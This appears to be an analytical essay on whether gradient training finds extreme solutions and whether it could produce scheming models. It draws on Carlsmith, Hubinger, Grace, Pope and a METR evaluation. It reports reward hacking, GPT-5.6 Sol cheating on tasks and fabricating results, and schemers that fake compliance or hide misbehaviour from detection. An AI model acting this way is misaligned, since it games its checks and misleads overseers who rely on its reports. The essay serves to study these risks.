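The article's example is a 2009 talk by Jürgen Schmidhuber. He proposed that an AI should maximise its gains in compressing what it senses, and expected this to produce science and art. Yudkowsky objected that the AI could do better by building devices that encrypt long runs of ones and zeros and then reveal the keys. The objection works only if the AI's search finds these devices. The article accepts this dependence, since it lists "mild optimization", in which the AI stops short of the maximum, as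 one of the partial remedies.

Much of this literature concerns agents with unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky (2015) describes AIXI, Marcus Hutter's formal model of an ideal agent, as a central example. AIXI predicts much as Solomonoff induction does, then takes the action with the highest expected reward.

*Unbounded analysis* defends this approach with the history of chess. In 1950, Claude Shannon described perfect play as an exhaustive search of all legal moves, which no real computer could finish. Practical programs needed further ideas, and 47 years passed before the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. On this account, knowing the ideal solution clarified the problem. Results about idealised agents may still fail to carry over to realistic ones.

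Bostrom's version of the argument requires less than a global optimum. Popular Science's *How To Create Super-Intelligent Machines That Won’t Kill Us* paraphrases his definition as an AI discovering "some way of satisfying its final goal" that violates its programmers' intentions, so any such way counts, not only the best. The chapter summary comes closer to a claim about the maximum, because it describes the request as "most satisfiable" in destructive ways. It also notes that these failures presuppose an unprecedentedly competent agent, which is still a weaker requirement than a global optimum.

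*Edge instantiation* contains both versions of the argument. Its hypothesis is about the maximum, but a further example shows that the failure may need little maximising. Someone tells an agent to fill a cauldron, meaning about four buckets of water, and it floods the workplace because more water scores higher. If the designer changes the score to 1 for at least four buckets and 0 otherwise, the agent can still raise its chance of success from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent by filling the cauldron over and over. If the designer then tells it to accept any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999, flooding the workplace still qualifies. A single stage in the process that proposes plans may rank flooding above the four buckets if it optimises strongly for something else, such as using little disk space. The article adds that the problem is much less severe for less advanced agents, so the strength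 of the search still matters.

### What the hardness results refute

In these sources, the optimiser is usually the AI itself, choosing among plans. The hardness results concern an earlier search, through a network's weights during training, so they bear on the classic argument only if training is the optimiser and the loss is the objective. The search premise then becomes the claim that training ends near the lowest population loss, whatever the objective. Hidden parity refutes that claim, but it doesn't settle whether training gets near the lowest loss for other families of objectives.

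Taken literally, the smile example is easy for a local search because, unlike parity, it has a slope to follow. The number of faces is the amount of material divided by the size of each face, so making every face slightly smaller always raises the score. A search that follows this slope reaches the extreme without comparing distant options.

Real plans are less smooth than this formula. There is no obvious series of small changes, each producing more smiles, that leads from telling jokes to manufacturing molecular faces. Local search depends on such a path to reach an extreme solution, and the solution's high score does not guarantee that one exists.

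kh, in *kh's shortform*, a series of informal notes, makes this point about neural networks generally and holds that gradient descent "strongly does not find global optima". Repeated training runs often end with similar losses, which can look like evidence that they all find the best solution. It may only reflect averaging. Suppose a network could learn 1,000 separate useful structures and each run picks up any given one with probability 0.7. Every run would then learn about 700, give or take 15, and every run would miss about 300.

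As a counterexample, kh cites experiments in which researchers train a network, keep only a well-chosen part of it, and retrain that part from a new random start. The retrained part does much worse, so training from a random start fails to find better weights that exist. The main exception is that very large networks can reach zero training loss.

kh compares two craters that look identical at the bottom, one isolated and one with a valley leading down into it. Far more starting points lead to the crater with the valley, just as gradient descent learns a staircase function far more easily than a parity.

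None of this affects the objective premise or the extremes premise. In parity, the global optimum of the population loss is exactly the rule the designer wants, not a perverse extreme, but the search is too weak to find it.

### Harm from a bad solution that is easy to reach

We can weaken the argument to claim only that the search finds some harmful option with a high score, even if it misses the optimum. How common such options are then matters more than how high they score. If one option in 1,000 is of this kind, a search that tries 1,000 at random has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one, and a search that tries 5,000 almost certainly will. If the proportion is one in 10³⁰, no feasible random search has a realistic chance of finding one.

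Reinforcement learning has produced examples of the common kind. DeepMind (2020) describes a boat-racing game in which the trained boat circled a marina collecting points instead of finishing the course. In a block-stacking task, the reward depended on the height of a red block's bottom face, and an agent could earn it by turning the block over instead of stacking it. Both solutions are easier to reach than the intended ones.

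A weaker optimiser can even make unintended behaviour more likely. In the XOR problem, SGD learns the shortcut, which a global search of the population loss would not select. The limits of gradient descent favour unintended behaviour whenever it is easy to reach and the intended behaviour is hard to reach.

Critics can reply that easily reached failures also turn up early, in testing, when little is at stake. A boat going in circles harms nobody, and its designers can change the reward. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, goes further, arguing that trained systems usually land close to their target. She compares human values with faces. Leaving out the nose ruins a face, but image generators almost never leave it out. She thinks people writing values down by hand might miss one, as a child drawing from memory might forget the nose. More training data should shrink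 the remaining gap between a system and its target. She sets aside systems that hide their goals during training, where the gap could be any size.

*Edge instantiation* anticipates the reply about testing. If the designer forbids the cauldron agent to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it builds other agents that flood the room, so the fix only moves the maximum to another extreme. When simple fixes work on early failures, developers could wrongly conclude that such fixes will keep working, even though a more capable system has options that never came up in development.

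Grace's comparison seems strongest for training that imitates examples. A face generator scores best by matching real faces, so its objective has no strange high-scoring solutions. A game score or a count of completed tasks can have them, and we can infer little about those objectives from face generators. The boat and block examples show that such solutions exist and that training reaches some of them, but they are not evidence that training reaches dangerous ones.

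### Objectives with a path of smaller gains

The proofs of failure mostly concern targets with no intermediate steps, but training objectives for practical tasks may well have such steps. Developers also add them on purpose, through curricula, worked solutions and rewards for partial progress. Gradient descent may therefore get much closer to the best solution on these objectives than it does on parity.

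In *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”* (2021), Cotra wrote that a modest-sized network able to do the most demanding human work might exist even if SGD had an astronomically small chance of finding its weights. She still thought it plausible that training such models would become affordable within decades. Recent models can complete software tasks that take people hours, which supports her view, although this falls well short of the open-ended work she had in mind.

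These intermediate steps do not necessarily lead to the extreme solution, however. If kh is right that training builds only structures that can be reached through individually useful additions, each addition has to lower the loss on the training data. Many steps towards writing good software do this, but no training example rewards steps towards converting the planet into something else. Intermediate steps are therefore better evidence that training produces capable systems than that it produces the most extreme solution to its own loss. kh is about 95 per cent confident in such claims about what training builds, but they are informal and draw mainly on toy cases, so they are more useful for deciding what to test than as a guarantee.

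Developers could also replace gradient descent with a stronger search. *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* is more optimistic about the present approach and lists many alternatives that researchers have tried, including learned optimisers, program search and simulated evolution of network designs. This is some reason to expect training to remain a local search, but it doesn't limit the searches that a trained network can run.

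### A limit on training is not a limit on the trained system

Training uses averaged gradients to search through weights. The trained system can search through other things, such as moves in a game, plans or computer programs, and it need not use gradients. Cotra illustrates exhaustive search with tic-tac-toe, where a programmer can list strategies and play them against each other. Searching through moves is even easier. There are at most 362,880 orders in which to fill the nine squares, so a short program can find the best move from any position almost instantly. A language model that writes and runs this program carries out a global search, even though gradient descent trained the model. GPT-5 did something comparable when it used code to recover hidden parities.

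The hardness results therefore divide into limits on learning from averages and limits on every algorithm:

| Problem | Gradient descent on the examples | Trained system that can run code |
|---|---|---|
| Long hidden parity, correct labels | Fails | Can solve it by Gaussian elimination |
| Long hidden parity, many wrong labels | Fails | No efficient method known |
| Function with a secret cryptographic key | Fails, if the cryptography is sound | Fails, if the cryptography is sound |
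| Best move in a very small game | Depends on the training | Can check every line of play |

Grace's main objection concerns the lower rows. Maximising a utility function exactly is computationally intractable, so any physical system that pursues a goal is at most what she calls a pseudo-agent. Pseudo-agents range from a thermostat to a system that builds a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. Near the thermostat end, she imagines a house-tidying robot made of a huge number of "if X, then Y" reflexes. It could tidy reliably without searching for new and strange ways to do so. She also expects buyers to avoid systems that maximise too zealously, if these tend to cause damage.

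Her objection shows that AIXI is a poor description of anything people will build. But she places humans on the same spectrum and considers them close enough to maximisers to be alarming. Defenders of the classic argument add that the danger comes from what a system can do, not how it does it. A system that plans well enough to outdo human researchers has examined many options that its designers did not, however far it is from the ideal. The cauldron example also needs only one strongly optimising stage, which could be a tool that runs exhaustive search.

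In one future Grace sketched, demand was mostly for systems like GPT or DALL-E, which transform inputs without trying to bring anything about. Developers have since built models that work through long software tasks, which is evidence against that future. It isn't evidence against her broader point, because a system can plan for hours without consistently maximising anything.

### A measured case

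A recent evaluation gives some idea of how far a stated objective can differ in practice from what its designers intended. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 software tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*). METR uses these tasks to estimate a model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time.

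In some runs, the model broke the rules or exploited loopholes instead of solving the task as intended. METR detected this more often than with any public model it had tested in the same software set-up. The estimate depends heavily on how these runs count:

| Treatment of rule-breaking runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
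| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

Counting the runs as successes scores the model by the stated objective, and counting them as failures scores it by what the task designers wanted. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 24. That factor is imprecise, because 270 hours is far longer than any task in the set and METR considers none of the three figures robust. Leaving the runs out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

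The evaluation is good evidence for the weaker form of the argument but poor evidence for the stronger form. On ordinary software tasks, a model trained with gradient methods found solutions that would have scored well but that its testers had ruled out, and nothing suggests it needed a global optimum to do so. However, nobody measured whether these solutions were the best available, and breaking the rules of a coding test is very far from the outcomes Yudkowsky and Bostrom describe. The figures also don't distinguish what the model learned in training from what it worked out during a task. METR believes the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions also affect how often a model cheats.

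The 270-hour figure does not indicate a sudden leap in ability either. METR concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. According to Transformer, the standard method put the model roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos.

METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published report. METR says it did not change its conclusions in response to their review. According to R&D World, OpenAI itself acknowledges in its system card for GPT-5.6 that the model cheated on tasks and fabricated research results.

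METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly. If OpenAI could catch and report this, it would probably also notice more dangerous tendencies, such as systematic attempts to gain power. METR would worry more about a later model that showed much less misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

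## Which goals and strategies gradient training can reach

The argument from extreme solutions is about how far a search optimizes its objective. Other risk arguments are about choices the objective leaves open. Many different networks could score equally well in training, and some of them would behave badly afterwards, so the question is which kind training will produce. METR's worry about a later model that has learned to avoid detection is an example.

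Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, analyses the case that worries people most. In his terms, a schemer is a model that performs well in training because this helps it, or other AIs, to gain power later. Scheming has three requirements:

1. The model understands that it is in training and roughly how training works.
2. It has a goal that concerns what happens after the episode, which is the stretch of time over which training rewards its behaviour.
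3. Earning high reward now is a good way to serve that goal later, for instance because training would otherwise change the goal.

### Counting the models that score well

Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins in a game. A model with that goal scores well. So does a model whose goal is to collect gold objects, if every gold object in the training games is a coin, and so does a model whose goal is the reward itself. A schemer collects coins only as a means to a long-term goal, which could be almost anything, such as making as many paperclips or staples as possible. Far more possible schemers than other models therefore score well. The conclusion of the counting argument is that, other things being equal, training will produce a schemer.

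Counting arguments that treat training as a random draw from all the models that score well are unreliable. They correctly predict that networks memorise the training examples for long parities, but wrongly predict the same for photographs, because they ignore that training favours some of the functions that fit the data over others.

Carlsmith does not accept the strict version of the argument either. He points out that people build cars even though most arrangements of car parts are not cars. He imagines 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal that scores well. If each step of gradient descent halved the set of candidates, 100 steps would cancel this ratio, and he understands that training a very large model may take more than a million. But the halving is an assumption. A gradient step can separate two models only if they differ in a way that affects the loss, and for hidden parities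 it hardly separates the candidates. A schemer whose training outputs exactly matched an honest model's would be just as hard to separate from that model.

He gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the argument. Many goals would lead to scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is good reason to think training avoids it. He admits that this version is unprincipled and informal.

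### Simple goals

A related argument is that gradient training seems to favour simple functions, and a schemer's long-term goal can be anything, including something very simple, whereas "follow instructions helpfully and honestly" is complicated. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, measures simplicity by the length of a program that would do what the network does.

In *Simplicity arguments*, a separately published part of his report, Carlsmith estimates how many fewer weights a model would need if it had a simpler goal. Suppose a model with a trillion weights uses at most 1 per cent of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. On average, each concept then takes at most a million weights, or a millionth of the total. A schemer's simpler goal would reduce the number of weights by much less than that, because the schemer still needs the concept of honesty to behave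 as its trainers expect. The reduction comes only from the weights that mark which concept is the goal. If the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, about 10¹⁵, a 50-bit label can pick out any of them, so a simpler goal reduces the number of weights by around 50 at most.

A schemer also has to do extra reasoning to work out that compliance serves its goal and to keep checking whether it is time to stop complying. Carlsmith guesses that this disadvantage outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal. He also derives an odd prediction from the simplicity argument. If "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, a model trained only on gold coins would end up with that goal, even if hydrogen never came up in training. He doubts this, partly because he suspects that the path training takes affects which goal the model ends up with.

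### Each step has to pay

Counting and simplicity arguments compare finished models, as a global search would, but gradient descent has to get from one model to another through small weight changes that each improve the reward. Carlsmith considers this a relatively strong objection to the idea that training turns an ordinary model into a schemer because schemers score higher.

Hubinger's example is a model whose goal is to collect gold coins in the current episode. Removing the time limit makes it care about gold coins over all time, which gives it a reason to comply now so that it can collect more later. This is a small change to describe, but there may be no intermediate change to the weights that raises reward. If the first chance to escape human control is a year away, a model that cares only about the next hour, day or week gains nothing by scheming, so lengthening its horizon slightly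 would not raise its reward.

Changing a network's goal is harder still if the network does not store the goal separately from everything else. Carlsmith contrasts a model that has a "goal slot", where training could replace the goal and leave the planning machinery unchanged, with one whose goals are spread across a tangle of habits and impulses. He compares the second kind to a person who mostly wants to spend time with family, since no tiny adjustment to that person's synapses would make them devoted to the far future.

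He still thinks scheming could arise, partly because people have poor intuitions about what small steps can reach in spaces with so many dimensions. Some people thought eyes could not evolve, and gradient descent may work as well as it does because such spaces usually contain a route to a good solution. Eyes could evolve because partial eyes were already useful, but the parity results show that a route is not enough when the slope along it is too slight to follow, as in the tree networks that Furman and colleagues studied.

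Scheming could also start in a small part of the model. One long-term drive among many might lead to a little strategic compliance. If this raised the reward, training could strengthen it gradually, as long as each increase raised the reward further.

In the more traditional story, the long-term goal arises for other reasons, for instance because developers train the model on long tasks or because nothing in training taught it a time limit. The model starts scheming once it understands its situation. Incrementalism is not much of an obstacle here, but the long-term goal still needs an explanation, and Carlsmith calls this one of the weaker parts of the story. Developers could also look for such goals early by offering the model a chance to give up gold coins now for more coins later, and penalising it when it accepts. In *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes*,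 Carlsmith warns that a model that has learned to predict large amounts of text may already be close to understanding its situation, which leaves little time for such tests. Once it does understand, a schemer could refuse the trade to look harmless.

In November 2023 he estimated an overall probability of about 25 per cent that standard training on varied, long, real-world tasks would produce a model that performs well in substantial part as a way of gaining power. This personal judgement assumes that the model is goal-directed, is somewhat better than humans, and understands its situation. He expected shorter tasks to lower the risk and more powerful models to raise it.

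Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* puts the chance of deceptive alignment far lower than Carlsmith does. Wheaton counts goal-directed behaviour among four properties the model would have to acquire, while Carlsmith assumes it, so the two figures measure different things.

### Does the route matter?

Incrementalism matters only if the route training takes affects where it ends. Inductive bias determines which model training produces among those that perform equally well, and *distillation of how likely is deceptive alignment* compares it to a Bayesian prior. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger says that researchers understand these biases poorly, so he considers two cases separately. With high path dependence, the final model depends heavily on the steps training happened to take. With low path dependence, training produces much the same model whatever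 the steps.

Carlsmith objects that "path dependence" mixes several questions: whether a different random start would change the result, whether slightly different training settings would, and whether it matters that training has to build a model piece by piece instead of jumping straight to the final model. Only the last question bears on incrementalism. For example, copies of the language model BERT that researchers trained on the same data sometimes generalised very differently, which suggests that the random start matters but doesn't show that the order of construction does.

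If SGD worked like Bayesian sampling, the order of the training data would not matter. It clearly matters for parity functions, since a curriculum can make a parity learnable. Whether it matters for large language models is an open question, and Carlsmith guesses that it does.

He also thinks that scheming is more likely if the order in which training finds models matters. In a direct comparison, he expects other models to beat schemers because schemers must do extra reasoning. A schemer would therefore most likely arise if training found a long-term goal early and then settled at a local maximum of the reward, where no small change is an improvement. A global search would leave such a maximum. Local search thus makes it harder for training to turn an ordinary model into a schemer, but also harder to turn a schemer back. SGD shows the same pattern on the XOR problem, where it learns the shortcut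 first and is then slow to learn the better rule.

### Does training favour networks that search?

A schemer has to plan, and people disagree about whether gradient descent favours networks that plan by searching. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al.) argued that it does, because a short search procedure with a simple objective can replace a long list of rules.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that the shortest program is the natural choice only if computing time doesn't matter. One of the shortest sorting programs shuffles a list at random until it happens to be in order, but it is also one of the slowest. A network has fixed computation and memory, which in the essay's example are 50 sequential steps of 100 million multiplications each and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Comparing candidates leaves less computation for improving a direct answer.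 The essay allows for exceptions, such as randomised mazes, which have no shortcuts to learn.

John Wentworth, another writer on AI alignment, replied that search in the relevant sense means general problem-solving. People solve hard problems mostly by breaking them into parts and looking for analogies, and compare few complete solutions. A network could plan in this way without evaluating a long list of candidates. The argument from limited computation also covers only a single pass through the network. A model that writes out its reasoning, or that runs code as GPT-5 did to recover hidden parities, can use far more computation. Both positions are conjectures about what large networks learn.

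### Pope's objections to Yudkowsky

Quintin Pope, who wrote the objections to Yudkowsky mentioned earlier, disputes several of his premises about what training produces.

Yudkowsky pictures the space of possible minds as a giant sphere, with all humans in one tiny region. Pope answers that practical training can reach only a thin slice of this space, because few learning methods work well and the data are mostly human text. He cites a technique that trains a network of about 30 million weights by moving it in at most 40 directions. This weakens arguments that count all conceivable minds, but a thin slice can still contain both honest models and schemers. A slice with 40 directions and only ten distinguishable positions along each would contain 10⁴⁰ networks.

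Yudkowsky also argues from evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who use contraception. Pope replies that evolution shaped only the genome, which sets up how a brain learns, and that early humans had no concept of genetic fitness to care about. He adds that gradient descent acts directly on the network that does the thinking, and that this network learns about human values from its data. Defenders of the risk argument can accept all of this, because a schemer needs an equally good concept of human values to comply convincingly. Having the concept therefore does not show which goal the model has.

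Pope also argues that training a network on an objective does not make that objective its goal. Language models predict text without wanting to, just as water flows downhill but does not dig deeper lake beds to flow further. This is a reason to doubt that training produces models whose goal is the reward itself, but not a reason to doubt that it produces schemers, which have a different goal.

Pope advises against rewarding an AI for bad actions, although he admits that this is hard when the reward function is itself a trained model whose details nobody knows. The advice works for bad actions that occur during training, but a successful schemer would avoid them until after training.

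### A strategy with k parts

Parity offers a way to make the incrementalism objection more precise. Suppose a strategy needs k separate changes to the network. Each has a strength between 0 and 1, and together they add

R × s₁ × s₂ × … × s_k

to the reward. If any one of them is missing, the others earn nothing, just as a guess at a hidden parity is useless without one of the relevant bits. The gradient for each change is R times the product of the other strengths. The relevant weights grew by the same rule in the specialised sparse-parity network that multiplied one weighted sum per block.

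If all the changes start at the same strength and nothing else affects them, the formula gives the time they need to reach full strength. The table compares this with the time for a single change that helps on its own.

| Changes that must come together | Relative time, starting strength 0.01 | Relative time, starting strength 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 100 | 10 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 55 |
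| 5 | 340,000 | 370 |

With five changes at strength 0.01, the gradient for each is R divided by 100 million. If each change also used up a little of the network's capacity, and this created an opposing gradient of even R divided by 10 million, all five would shrink and the strategy would never form.

These numbers follow from the formula, but applying them to scheming is only an analogy. The parity theorems concern random inputs and a target hidden among many equally likely ones. Scheming is not hidden in this way, because much human writing describes it.

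The analogy also fails because a pretrained model already has some information about how AI training works, can make plans, and has been trained on text about people who conceal their intentions. Pretraining built these abilities because each helps to predict text, so they work like the lower steps of a staircase function and reduce the leap that remains. Raising the starting strength from 0.01 to 0.1 cuts the relative time for five changes from 340,000 to 370. If four of the five are complete, the gradient for the last one is R, as large as for a change that is rewarded on its own.

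Reinforcement learning can also reward a combination before the weights make any of its parts likely. The model samples whole answers, so if one in 10,000 contained a schemer's complete reasoning, a million episodes would include about a hundred. Training would strengthen this reasoning only if those answers earned more reward than the model's other answers. They might not, because a model can earn the same reward by simply doing the task.

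The long-term goal is the part that training seems least likely to reward separately, because the reward depends only on what happens within the episode. Still, Carlsmith points out that developers arguably already teach some concern for the distant future, for instance when they train models to refuse to help with a bomb that would not go off for decades. Training on long tasks may push in the same direction. How strong the incrementalism objection is depends on how many parts a pretrained model still lacks and whether training would reward each one separately. So far, people on both sides can only conjecture about this.

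If a behaviour has no effect on the gradient, training neither creates nor removes it except by accident, when weight decay or updates made for other reasons change the weights that produce it.
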